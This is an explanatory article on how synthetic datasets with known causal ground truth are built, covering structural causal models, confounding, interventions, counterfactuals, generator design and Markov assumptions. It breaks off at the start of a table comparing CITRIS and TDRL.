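# Synthetic benchmarks with known causal ground truth: how they are built and what they can show about causal learning

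## Why do researchers generate data with known causes?

A synthetic causal benchmark is a dataset that a computer program, called a generator, produces from causes its author chose. The author decides which variables affect which, how strongly, and how much chance enters. These choices are the ground truth. A learning method receives only the data, and the author compares the method's output with the ground truth. Researchers use such benchmarks mainly to test methods for causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables cause which, and effect estimation, which means working out how much an outcome would change if somebody changed one of its causes.

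Researchers generate data with known causes because in most real systems nobody knows the true causes, and the data alone do not reveal them. The practice is very common. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) reviewed five years of computer science conferences and found 91 papers on causal methods that reported some evaluation. Of these, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 used nothing else.

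### A causal model in three equations

Suppose that somebody has a headache. Write S for its severity on a scale from 0 to 10, T for whether the person takes an aspirin (1 for yes, 0 for no), and P for the pain an hour later. A very crude account of what happens is:

S = U_S

T = 1 if S + U_T is above 5, and 0 otherwise

P = S − 2T + U_P

Together with a probability distribution for the three U terms, these equations make up a structural causal model (SCM). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of modelled variables, and one function per modelled variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its background inputs. The equals sign in these equations is an assignment, as in a programming language. Taking an aspirin lowers the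 later pain by two points, but lowering the later pain with a cold compress does not change whether the person took an aspirin.

A variable's direct causes are called its parents, so S and T are the parents of P. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph, here S → T, S → P and T → P. The U terms are noise, the part of each variable that nothing else in the model explains. For example, U_T might be a person's general willingness to take pills, and U_P might be a nap or a crying child.

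Severity is also a confounder, a common cause of two variables, because a bad headache makes people more likely to take aspirin and also leaves them in more pain later. People who took aspirin may therefore report more pain after an hour than people who didn't, even though every tablet helped. Confounding can even link variables that have no effect on each other. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, mention the correlation across countries between the number of breeding storks and the number of human births, which land area could explain.

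An intervention sets a variable from outside. Researchers write do(T = 1) for giving everyone an aspirin regardless of their headache. They compute the result by replacing the second equation with T = 1 and leaving the other two unchanged. This removes the arrow from S to T, and therefore the confounding.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case that has already happened. Suppose a person's headache started at 6, the person took an aspirin, and the pain after an hour was 3. The third equation then gives 6 − 2 + U_P = 3, so this person's noise was −1. With the same noise and severity but T set to 0, the equation gives 5, which is the pain the person would have had without the aspirin.

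### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about association, which we can answer from a table of past cases. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question.

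A model that answers questions at a higher level also answers those below it, but the reverse does not hold. Pearl's example is a shop owner who wonders what would happen if they doubled a price. The shop's sales records may include days when the price was twice as high, but it had risen for some reason, perhaps a shortage, that may also have changed what customers did. Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions either, because nobody can go back to the patients who received a drug in a trial and see how they would have fared without it.

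The gap between the levels can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people also have high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe a certain drug. Resistant people always survive if they take the drug and survive 70% of the time if they do not. The others never survive with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it. In this population's records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, because the drug went mostly to resistant people. The drug therefore appears to save lives, but only 25% of the population would survive if everyone were given it, compared with 40% if no one were.

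The same equations also imply that about 2% of the people who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. No trial could produce this counterfactual figure. The researchers can compute it only because they wrote the equations.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. For almost every SCM, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions at the levels above it undetermined. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a suitably built neural network can represent any SCM in full, but that the same limit applies to it. Many networks fit the same passive observations equally well but predict different effects of an intervention.

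### Two models that fit the same data

Two variables are enough to show how this happens. In one model, A causes B. A is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and B = 0.8A plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.6. In the other model, B causes A. B is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and A = 0.8B plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.6.

Suppose A causes B. A is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and B is 0.8 times A plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. The variance of B is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.6² = 1, and the covariance of A and B is 0.8. If B causes A instead, with the same numbers, both variances are again 1 and the covariance is again 0.8. Means, variances and covariance completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models generate exactly the same distribution of data. Their predictions differ only when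 someone intervenes on A or B.

| | A causes B | B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean of B among cases where A happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of B after do(A = 2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Mean of A after do(B = 2) | 0 | 1.6 |

In the model where B causes A, setting A to 2 removes the equation for A and leaves the mean of B at 0. A million more observations would not help anyone choose between the two models. The same problem arises with any linear model with normal noise, and Mooij and colleagues give the formula for reversing one. They also show that if the equations can take any form, a model in the reverse direction can always reproduce the joint distribution of two continuous variables.

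The graphs A → B and B → A are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same conditional independences among their variables (in this case none). A graph and all its equivalents form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found that two acyclic graphs (those in which no variable is its own indirect cause) are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same cases of two unlinked variables with arrows into a third.

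The rule already separates some graphs with three variables. The chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c are equivalent, because in all three a and c are independent once b is known. But in a → b ← c, a and c are independent until b is known, and then become dependent. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to start. An empty battery and a broken starter are independent, but if the car does not start and the battery is full, a broken starter becomes more likely. A method that tests for independence can therefore identify a → b ← c, but it cannot distinguish the two chains and the fork from one another.

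A causal quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) express this in terms of models, where a quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the available data also agree on the quantity. The effect of A on B is not identifiable, because it is 0.8 in one model and zero in the other.

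An experiment on A would settle the direction, and so would outside knowledge. For example, if A is the altitude of a weather station and B is the temperature there, we know that warming the station would not raise its altitude. Without either, researchers restrict the form that the equations may take. Mooij and colleagues list several restrictions that make the direction identifiable, among them linear equations whose noise is not normally distributed, and nonlinear equations with additive noise. In a nonlinear model of this kind, the spread of the effect around its average is the same for every value of the cause. In the reverse direction, the spread of the cause usually changes shape with the value of the effect, so the reversed model no longer has the permitted form. A real system may not obey the restriction, but researchers who build a generator can ensure that it does.

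### Why real ground truth is scarce

Anyone can check a program that labels photographs by looking at the photographs. Looking at the data is not enough to check a causal method, because a wrong answer about whether A causes B may fit every observation. The correct answer has to come from an experiment, from someone who knows the system, or, if the data are synthetic, from the equations a researcher wrote to generate them.

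A person either takes an aspirin or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomized trials can still estimate average effects by comparing two groups that random assignment has made alike, but they are slow and expensive, and participants drop out. Many would also be unethical, since doctors may not randomly assign people to a harmful treatment. Poinsot and colleagues point out that no real dataset contains the answers to counterfactual questions about individuals.

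Establishing a whole causal graph takes more than one trial. By the usual definition, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing it changes the other while the experimenter holds everything else in the system fixed. Holding everything else fixed gets harder with each added variable. For an acyclic graph without hidden common causes, separate interventions on all variables but one are enough to establish the arrows, and fewer are often enough. Even so, these interventions are very difficult to carry out on a climate or an economy. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that real datasets with known causes often have only a few variables.

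Experts can supply a causal graph for real data, but they disagree. The best-known example is a set of single-cell protein measurements published by Karen Sachs and co-workers in 2005. In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, a review co-written by Sachs, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) report that 35% of recent papers testing causal discovery on real data used this dataset and no other real one. The graph that those papers treat as the truth varies from study to study and often omits feedback loops included in the 2005 article. When a method misses an arrow in the graph, either the method or the experts may be wrong.

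Researchers turned to simulation because the true causal graph of a real system is rarely known. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the reason evaluation relies on structural causal models (SCMs).

Brouillard and colleagues call it a misconception that real datasets are rare or can't be used to score methods. In their review of 167 causal discovery papers from 2019 to 2024, 62% used some real data and only 20% used synthetic data alone. When a dataset records interventions, researchers can test whether a method predicts the result of an intervention it has not seen, without needing a causal graph. Yet 89% of the studies that had real data of this kind did not make the comparison. Complete graphs and counterfactual answers are scarce, but measured results of single interventions are much less so.

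### What critics hold against simulation

The oldest complaint about simulated data is that they are unrealistic. A generator can contain only influences that its designer has thought of. Gentzel and colleagues borrow the phrase "unknown unknowns" for the other influences on a real system. Adding hidden variables does not capture these, because the designer has to invent those variables too. Simulated data also tend to satisfy perfectly the conditions that causal methods need, such as the absence of hidden common causes and the causal Markov condition (given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect). Brouillard and colleagues conclude that scores on such data overstate how well methods perform.

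Critics also complain that authors tune the simulation to their own method, often without meaning to. Someone whose algorithm outputs acyclic graphs is likely to generate data from acyclic graphs. According to Brouillard and colleagues, many synthetic datasets come from the same kind of model that the method under test fits. Even an honest author has to choose the number of variables, the shape of the equations and the strength of the noise, and each choice may favour one method over another.

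Gentzel and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the ground truth from real data. They recorded interventions on large software systems, had two discovery algorithms each learn a causal model from the records, and used each model to generate new data. The measured errors of the methods under test varied considerably depending on which algorithm had learned the model used as ground truth. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, which used 1,200 SCMs of three kinds and a few real datasets. The ranking of methods shifted substantially from one kind of data to another, and no method was best on all of them.

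Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still defend simulation, arguing that the problem is how researchers use it. Only a fully artificial model provides the correct answer to every causal question, including counterfactual ones, and only there can a researcher change one thing, such as the amount of confounding, while holding the rest constant. Combining real measurements with simulated outcomes does not remove the author's choices, because the simulated part still depends on them. They ask authors to state which causal models the generator can produce, which questions the test covers, what data the method receives, how the program draws its examples, and how often each kind of example occurs as a result. They also ask authors to test methods in cases where the methods' assumptions fail, starting from a simple case and adding one difficulty at a time. Their experiments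 show how unpredictably a method can behave when its assumptions do not hold.

This is a largely convincing reply to the complaint about tuning, provided that authors comply, because readers who know the choices can discount a result that depends on them. It helps less with realism. Researchers can deliberately add a hidden confounder or a measurement error, but they can only simulate the kinds of problems they already know about. Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that simulation is necessary but not sufficient, and they call for more datasets that pair a randomized trial with observational data.

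## How is a causal data generator built?

A generator turns random numbers and a set of choices into a table of data. Herman and colleagues divide the preparation into two steps. The program first draws a causal graph, then gives each variable an equation and a noise distribution. The result is an SCM like the one for the headache, except that the program picks most of the details at random, within limits the designer sets. It then samples data from this model and may damage the data to imitate a real study, for example by deleting a column or blanking some values.

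Every stage has settings that the designer can change, but changing one does not always leave the rest of the data as it was.

### Drawing the graph

A program can guarantee a graph without cycles by putting the variables in a random order and allowing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of variables has the same chance of being connected. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so a chance of 0.2 gives nine arrows on average. To build a scale-free graph, the program adds variables one at a time and tends to connect each new one to variables that already have many connections, so a few variables become hubs.

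Researchers usually test methods on both kinds. Herman and colleagues point out that neither resembles the sets of variables that scientists choose to measure, and that both produce some shapes more often than others. For example, there are 20 ways to place three connections among four named variables. Twelve form a line, four form a star, and four form a triangle with one variable left out. A program that chooses each of the 20 with equal probability produces, on average, three times as many lines as stars.

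Some designers vary the graph's shape on purpose. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) adds graphs made of clusters, and graphs in which every variable has an arrow to every later one. In the second kind, a method that gets the order of the variables wrong always gets arrows wrong too. Li and colleagues use ten families of graphs, including chains, trees and layered graphs, with 10 to 100 variables. Their program redraws any graph that has an isolated variable or too few arrows.

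The variables in a random graph have no meaning, so a designer who wants meaningful ones can write the graph by hand or take it from an existing model. Besides 1,000 random models, Li and colleagues' collection contains 100 that describe practical situations and 100 based on scientific formulas. AI agents and human reviewers worked on these together. One of them, with 20 variables and 26 arrows, concerns a house during a wildfire. Smoke near the house raises the reading of an official monitor, a high reading can trigger an alert, and the alert makes the residents more worried and keeps them indoors. A portable filter reduces the smoke inside. A reader can dispute any of these arrows, which is impossible when the variables have no meaning. But models like this take far more work to produce, so designers cannot vary them as systematically.

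### Choosing the equations

The graph determines which variables affect which, and the equations determine how. In the simplest case, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. According to Herman and colleagues, many studies draw each weight at random from the ranges −2 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 2, and give all noise a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the weights away from zero ensures that every arrow has a noticeable effect, but such ranges also leave patterns in the data that can reveal the causal order.

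Montagna and colleagues start from a nonlinear model with additive noise, in which each variable equals a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise. They draw the functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. In one variant, they cube the sum of the function's value and the noise. Other designers use a small neural network with random weights as the function. In the generator behind *FoundCause* (2026), some networks take the noise as an input, so the noise can change how a variable responds to its parents instead of only shifting its value. That generator also rescales each network's output to between −2 and 2, because values can otherwise grow without limit as they pass from one equation to the next.

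For variables with a few possible values, a designer can write a probability table, which gives the chance of each value for every combination of the parents' values. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two well-known medical models of this kind. ASIA has eight variables related to lung disease, and ALARM has 37 related to patients in intensive care.

A table is enough to generate data and to simulate interventions, but it does not settle counterfactuals. Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1, and that Y is 1 with probability 0.6 when X = 1 and 0.3 when X = 0. At least two populations fit this table:

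| How Y responds to X | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Same as X | 40% | 30% |
| Opposite of X | 10% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 20% | 30% |

If Y = 1 means recovery and X is a drug, the drug prevents recovery in a tenth of the first population and in nobody in the second. No experiment on groups could distinguish the two populations. The generator in *CausalProfiler* (2025) therefore divides the range of the noise into regions and assigns each region a rule like those in the left column. Each unit's noise value determines which rule it follows, so every counterfactual has a definite answer.

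Some designers use existing formulas as the equations. In one of Li and colleagues' formula-based models, sea-level pressure follows exactly from the pressure, height and temperature at a weather station, and the randomness comes from the inputs and the instruments. Other designers fit the equations to real measurements, such as those from an assembly line. Herman and colleagues caution that these fitted generators are often useful only in the field the data came from.

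### Setting the noise

Noise varies in shape and size. The shape matters because, in the earlier example, normal noise combined with linear equations hid the direction of the arrow between A and B. Montagna and colleagues produce unusual shapes by passing normal noise through a random neural network. Li and colleagues use 15 kinds of noise, including skewed noise, noise with rare extreme values, and noise whose size depends on the values of the parents.

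The size of the noise matters relative to the influence of the parents, a comparison known as the signal-to-noise ratio. Giving every variable the same noise variance does not keep this ratio constant. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The previous variable therefore accounts for half of the second variable's variance, two thirds of the third's and three quarters of the fourth's. Later variables become steadily easier to predict, even though the designer did not specify this.

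A program can control the parents' share of a variable's variance directly by first computing the variance they contribute and then choosing the noise variance that gives the target share. If the parents contribute a variance of 4, noise of variance 1 leaves them with 80% of the total, and noise of variance 36 leaves them with 10%. Li and colleagues do this for some variables, with target shares between 10% and 90%. Herman and colleagues describe an earlier design that always gives the parents and the noise equal shares.

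### Sampling in causal order

Once the model is complete, the program goes through the variables in causal order. For each one, it draws a noise value and puts it into the variable's equation along with the parents' values, which it has already computed. Each pass produces one row of the table. A well-designed program also saves the noise values, which are needed to compute counterfactuals.

Random settings sometimes produce useless data. Li and colleagues reject a dataset if, for example, a column hardly varies or two columns have a correlation above 0.99.

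### A hidden common cause

Three equations are enough to show how a designer controls confounding:

U = N_U

X = aU + N_X

Y = bX + cU + N_Y

The three N terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The program computes all three columns and then deletes U. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, intervening to raise X by one raises Y by 0.5, whatever the value of c.

Someone who has only X and Y might fit a straight line to predict Y from X. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is a² + 1, and the covariance is b(a² + 1) + ca, so the slope is

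b + ca/(a² + 1)

The added term is the confounding, and the designer can set it to any value by changing c.

| c | Slope of the fitted line | Share of Y's variance that the line explains | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 57% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

The line predicts Y best when c = 1, where its slope is twice the true effect, so good predictions are not evidence that a method has found the effect. When c = −1, the influence of U exactly cancels that of X, and X and Y are unrelated in the data.

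If the program reuses the same random numbers for each value of c, the column for X stays identical and only Y changes. Raising c from 0 to 1 also increases the variance of Y from 1.5 to 3.5, so a method sensitive to variance may give a different answer for that reason alone. Changing the other coefficient, a, is a poor way to control the amount of confounding. With c = 1, the slope is too high by 0.5 when a = 1 but by only 0.3 when a = 3, because a larger a also spreads out the values of X.

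*Mechanism Learning* (Mao and Little, 2024) uses a switch of this kind to test a method that corrects for confounding. The model predicts a cause from its effect, and the coefficient linking the hidden variable to the effect is 5 in the confounded data and 0 in the unconfounded data. An ordinary regression trained on confounded data had a typical error of 0.77 on new confounded data and 1.08 on unconfounded data. With the correction, the errors were 2.00 and 0.79, so a test on confounded data alone would have favored the ordinary regression.

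In larger graphs the designer needs a rule for placing the hidden causes. Montagna and colleagues give each pair of variables a hidden common cause with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) generates complete data and then deletes columns at random, choosing again if no hidden common cause results. This check is needed because deleting a column does not always create confounding. If X affects M and M affects Y, removing M just leaves X as a cause of Y. The generator behind *FoundCause* favours hiding variables that have at least two direct effects.

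When a generator hides a variable, the correct graph must change too, because a method cannot be expected to recover arrows from a variable missing from its data. *CausalProfiler* converts the full graph into one that contains only the visible variables, with a double-ended arrow between any two that share a hidden cause. In the example, X and Y keep the arrow X → Y and gain a double-ended one.

A hidden cause can also change over time. *Causal Modeling with Stochastic Confounders* (Vo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of soil fertility, which affects both how a farmer treats a field and how much it yields, and which depends on the previous year's fertility. In the paper's model, the hidden variable at each step is a function of its previous value plus new noise. Treatments in different years are therefore related through the soil.

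Influences can also cancel without any hidden variable. Montagna and colleagues build such cases on purpose, with equations like these:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = f(X₁) + U₂

X₃ = f(X₁) − X₂ + U₃

Substituting the second equation into the third leaves X₃ = U₃ − U₂, so X₁ and X₃ are independent in the data even though X₁ is a direct cause of X₃.

### Measurement error and missing values

Noise in X changes X itself and therefore the variables it affects, while measurement error changes only the recorded value of X. Montagna and colleagues add measurement errors with a variance between 0.2 and 0.8 times that of the variable. In the example with c = 0, measurement error with 0.8 times the variance of X would lower the fitted slope from 0.5 to about 0.28, but the true effect would still be 0.5 because Y depends on the actual value of X.

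After computing the true values, a generator can damage the data in many other ways. The generator in *CDFM* (2026) rounds some variables to coarse steps. Li and colleagues add extreme values to about 2.5% of the entries in some datasets. In others they remove about 5% of the entries and fill the gaps with column averages plus a little random variation. None of this changes the causal graph or the effects, so any loss of accuracy compared with the clean data comes from the damage.

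### Interventions and replayed noise

To simulate an intervention, the program replaces one equation, as in the aspirin example, and recomputes every variable downstream. Under do(X = 1), Y becomes 0.5 + cU + N_Y, which averages 0.5. Y averages 0 under do(X = 0), so the true effect is 0.5 for every value of c.

Li and colleagues' mixed datasets contain 800 ordinary rows and 200 with an intervention. In each of the 200, the program picks one variable and sets it to a random value between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its usual range, to avoid extreme values. Extra columns record which variable it changed. Li and colleagues also test gentler interventions. One kind mixes the new value with the one the variable would otherwise have had, and another changes how strongly a variable responds to its parents without cutting it off from them.

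Computing a counterfactual requires evaluating the same unit twice. With c = 1, a unit with U = 1, N_X = 0.2 and N_Y = −0.3 has X = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and Y = 0.6 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.3. To find what Y would have been under do(X = 0), the program keeps the three noise values, sets X to 0, and recomputes Y as 0 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Setting X to 0 therefore changes this unit's Y by 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6.

Suppose the program instead drew new noise for the second run and got U = −0.5 and N_Y = 0.4. Y would be −0.1, and the apparent effect would be −1.4, mostly from comparing two different units. Such errors average out over many units, so fresh noise is good enough for average effects but not for individual ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this by turning off noise storage in their generator. The ordinary data were as good as before, but the score for counterfactual validity fell from 1 to 0.

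In a model this simple, someone who knew that b = 0.5 could get the right answer without the noise by subtracting 0.5 × 1.2 from 1.3, which gives 0.7. Using the fitted slope of 1.0 instead would give 0.1. But if the effect of X on Y depended on U, as in Y = bXU + N_Y, each unit would have its own effect, and someone without the stored value of U could not in general work it out.

### Rendering the variables as images or text

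Many learning systems take images or text as input, so some generators end by turning the variables into images or text. Mao and Little start from photographs of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. A hidden variable affects both which digit appears and how bright the background is, so sixes tend to have brighter backgrounds. One parameter controls the link between the hidden variable and the digit. At 0.5, both digits are equally likely whatever the hidden variable's value, so brightness doesn't help predict the digit. A simple classifier they trained on the confounded images was right on 95% of similar images and 74% of images without the link.

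Generating text usually requires a language model, which may not follow the facts it is given, whereas brightening a photograph follows a fixed rule. Cheng and colleagues gave language models sets of values from ALARM and asked for texts that matched them. On the first attempt, a model with 70 billion parameters got 82% of the common combinations right but only 18% of the rare ones, which it tended to replace with something more typical. Discarding the failures would have removed mostly rare cases and changed the intended distribution. The researchers instead told the model what it had got wrong and let it try up to ten times, which raised accuracy to 99% on common combinations and 88% on rare ones. They also note that the model writes the texts for a factual case and its counterfactual separately, so the wording can differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

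### The Composable Causality toolkit

Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, present a generator for time series, which are repeated measurements of the same variables. Its general equation is

X_i(t) = f_i(parents of X_i(t), N_i(t))

where t is the time step. A parent may be another variable at the same moment, or a variable up to a fixed number of steps earlier.

The toolkit divides the specification of a dataset into five components, and a user can change any of them without touching the others:

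- The graph can be random or one of nine drawn by hand, with four, six or eight variables and influences that reach back two, three or four steps.
- The mechanism can be linear, polynomial or a neural network, among other forms.
- The noise can be normal, skewed or heavy-tailed, and its size can drift over time.
- The observation mask decides which values are missing.
- The intervention policy decides which variable the program sets, when, and to what value.

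The user can also add a trend or a seasonal cycle to the finished series. These do not pass through the equations, so the graph stays the same.

The toolkit produces counterfactuals by replaying noise. It runs the model once and saves every noise value. Then it returns to the moment of the intervention, sets the chosen variable, and runs the rest again with the saved noise. Suppose that A and B follow the equations

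A(t) = 0.5A(t − 1) + N_A(t)

B(t) = 0.4A(t − 1) + N_B(t)

and that A happens to be 2 at step 3. Setting it to 0 lowers A by 1 at step 4 and by 0.5 at step 5. It lowers B by 0.8 at step 4, by 0.4 at step 5 and by 0.2 at step 6. The saved noise is the same in both runs and cancels when the program subtracts one from the other, so these differences are exact up to the computer's rounding.

Ferdous and Gani designed the toolkit in response to two common kinds of benchmark. Some are fixed datasets that nobody can alter after release. Others, including their own earlier TimeGraph, are sets of scripts that each generate data with one combination of equations, noise and missing values. If a method does well on one script and badly on another that differs in all three respects, the result does not show which difference mattered. To find out, a researcher would have to write a new script for every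 combination.

Missing values show the advantage of building a generator from separate components. The toolkit removes 20% of the values at random in one version of its test data. In another it removes the highest 20% of each variable's values, as might happen if a sensor failed at high readings. Everything else, including the noise, stays the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the better of the two methods that could handle gaps scored 0.75 on the first version and 0.62 on the second, so the difference must come from which values were missing. The toolkit also draws one set of random weights for each graph, uses it in every version, and repeats each test with ten different sets of noise. A lucky set of weights cannot explain a difference between versions, but the results cover only one set of weights per graph.

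The five components do not include hidden common causes. The toolkit assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent, and it assigns the treatment by coin flip in its tests of effect estimation. These tests therefore lack the control that c provides in the three-equation example, although Ferdous and Gani plan to add confounded treatments in the next release.

Separate settings also do not guarantee separate effects on the data. Replacing normal noise with another kind in the toolkit's linear model changes which arrows a method can identify. With normal noise, the data determine the arrows from the past but only some of those between variables at the same moment, while with other noise they determine all of them. A method might therefore score better after the change only because more arrows can be identified. Changing the mechanism has side effects too. Ferdous and Gani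 found that all four effect estimation methods they tested had errors 13% to 25% smaller on a nonlinear version of the data than on the linear one. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, a kind of square root, which compresses large values and so reduces the variation in the effects being estimated.

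## Why do generators assume Markov structure and independent noise?

Most of the generators described so far draw each variable's noise separately from all the other noise, and those that produce time series usually let the next state depend only on a few recent ones. Researchers use the word "Markov" in connection with both habits, but the assumptions are different. The causal Markov condition is about a causal graph: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its direct or indirect effect. A first-order Markov process is about time: given the present state of a system, its next state is independent of all earlier ones. A system can satisfy either without the other. (The "Markov-consistent" generators that Herman and colleagues propose are something else again, since there the term means that the strength of an arrow does not depend on the shape of the graph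 elsewhere.)

### The causal Markov condition

A simplified version of the wildfire model has only three variables and two arrows, one from the monitor reading to the alert and one from the alert to the residents' worry. Among days with an alert, the exact reading then gives no further information about how worried people are.

Every SCM has this property if its graph has no cycles and its noise terms are jointly independent. To see why, take any variable X and consider all the variables that X does not affect, even indirectly. X's parents are among them, because the graph has no cycles. The program computes each of these variables from its own noise and the values of its causes. None of those causes can be X or an effect of X, or the variable would be an effect of X too. The program therefore computes all these variables without using X's noise. Since X's noise is independent of all the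 other noise terms, it is also independent of everything the program computes from them.

When X's parents are fixed at particular values, only X's own noise can still vary in its equation. The other variables that X does not affect give no information about that noise, so X is independent of them given its parents.

The condition also simplifies the joint probability of all the variables. Any joint probability is a product of terms in which each variable depends on all the variables before it in some order. If the order is causal, the Markov condition removes everything but the parents from each term:

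p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In the wildfire example, the joint distribution is p(reading) × p(alert | reading) × p(worry | alert). An unrestricted joint distribution of ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 numbers to specify, but 40 are enough if it factors in this way and no variable has more than two parents.

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) points out that leaving out a common cause makes the noise terms dependent. If a designer deletes a common cause U from the equations X = aU + N_X and Y = cU + N_Y, the remaining noise terms are aU + N_X and cU + N_Y. When U has variance 1, their covariance is ac. X and Y are then correlated although neither affects the other, which the Markov condition rules out for a graph with no arrow between them.

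Cyclic equations may have no solution. For example, X = Y + N_X and Y = X + N_Y can both hold only if the two noise terms sum to zero. Even when cyclic equations can be solved, the Markov condition no longer holds automatically, as *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) explains.

### Faithfulness and causal sufficiency

Under the Markov condition, arrows missing from the causal graph imply independences in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from influences that happen to cancel. In one set of equations from Montagna and colleagues, X₁ affects X₃ by two routes of equal and opposite strength, so the Markov condition holds but faithfulness fails.

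*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) defends faithfulness on the ground that influences cancel only if coefficients match exactly. If a program draws the coefficients at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact match is zero. This argument is good for generated data but weaker for systems that people designed, or that evolved, to cancel disturbances. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so with a good thermostat the indoor temperature hardly varies with the weather, although the weather affects it. Influences that nearly cancel are also a problem, because a test may well miss the small correlation that remains. With 10,000 observations, a correlation of 0.02 is only about twice its standard error.

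A set of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of any two of its members. In the headache example, severity, aspirin and later pain form a sufficient set, but aspirin and later pain alone do not, because severity affects both. In real data, nobody can be sure that a set is sufficient.

### First-order processes

Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, define a first-order Markov process as one in which the variables at time t are independent of those at time t − k, given those at time t − 1, for every k above 1. A simple example with two variables is

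x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + n_t

y_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + 0.5y_{t−1} + m_t

where all the n and m terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If y also depended on x two steps back, the process would be second-order. A program can turn any process of finite order into a first-order one by counting the last few values as part of the present state, so assuming first order costs little as long as influences reach back only a fixed number of steps.

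The causal Markov condition applies to a time series if the graph has a separate node for each variable at each step. When the noise is independent across variables and steps, and no arrow spans more than one step, the condition implies that the process is first-order. An influence delayed by three steps violates the first-order property but not the causal Markov condition. If a new hidden shock affects both x and y at each step, the pair can still form a first-order process, but their noise terms are dependent.

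Most generators also assume causal stationarity, which means that the equations stay the same over time, though the distribution of the data may still change. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give the example of a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus new noise. Its equation never changes, but its variance grows without limit.

### What the assumptions make possible

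Sampling becomes easy, since in a first-order process the program needs to remember only the latest state.

An intervention that sets a variable replaces only that variable's own term in the product for the joint probability (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*). Forcing the alert to sound replaces p(alert | reading) and leaves p(worry | alert) unchanged. Anyone who knows the graph can therefore calculate the effects of interventions from ordinary data. This fails when the noise is dependent. In the earlier example of a hidden cause with c = 1, the slope of Y on X is 1.0 in ordinary data but 0.5 when somebody sets X, so the intervention changes p(y | x).

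The designer can also calculate the best possible forecast. In the two-variable process, the best forecast of y_t is 0.5x_{t−1} + 0.5y_{t−1}, and its average squared error is 1, the variance of m_t. Since the variance of y is about 2.07, no forecaster can explain more than about 52% of it. A neural network that explains 51% has therefore captured nearly all the predictable variance. With real data, this limit is unknown, so nobody could tell whether 51% was good.

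### Recovering hidden factors from video

The assumptions matter most in identifiability proofs, especially when a method is not given the variables. In causal representation learning, the input might be a video, and the method has to infer the underlying factors, such as an object's position and the colour of the light, and the causal links between them. CITRIS (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) and TDRL (Yao, Chen and Zhang, *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, 2022) both come with proofs that they can do this under certain conditions.

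| | CITRIS | TDRL (basic version) |
|---|---|---|
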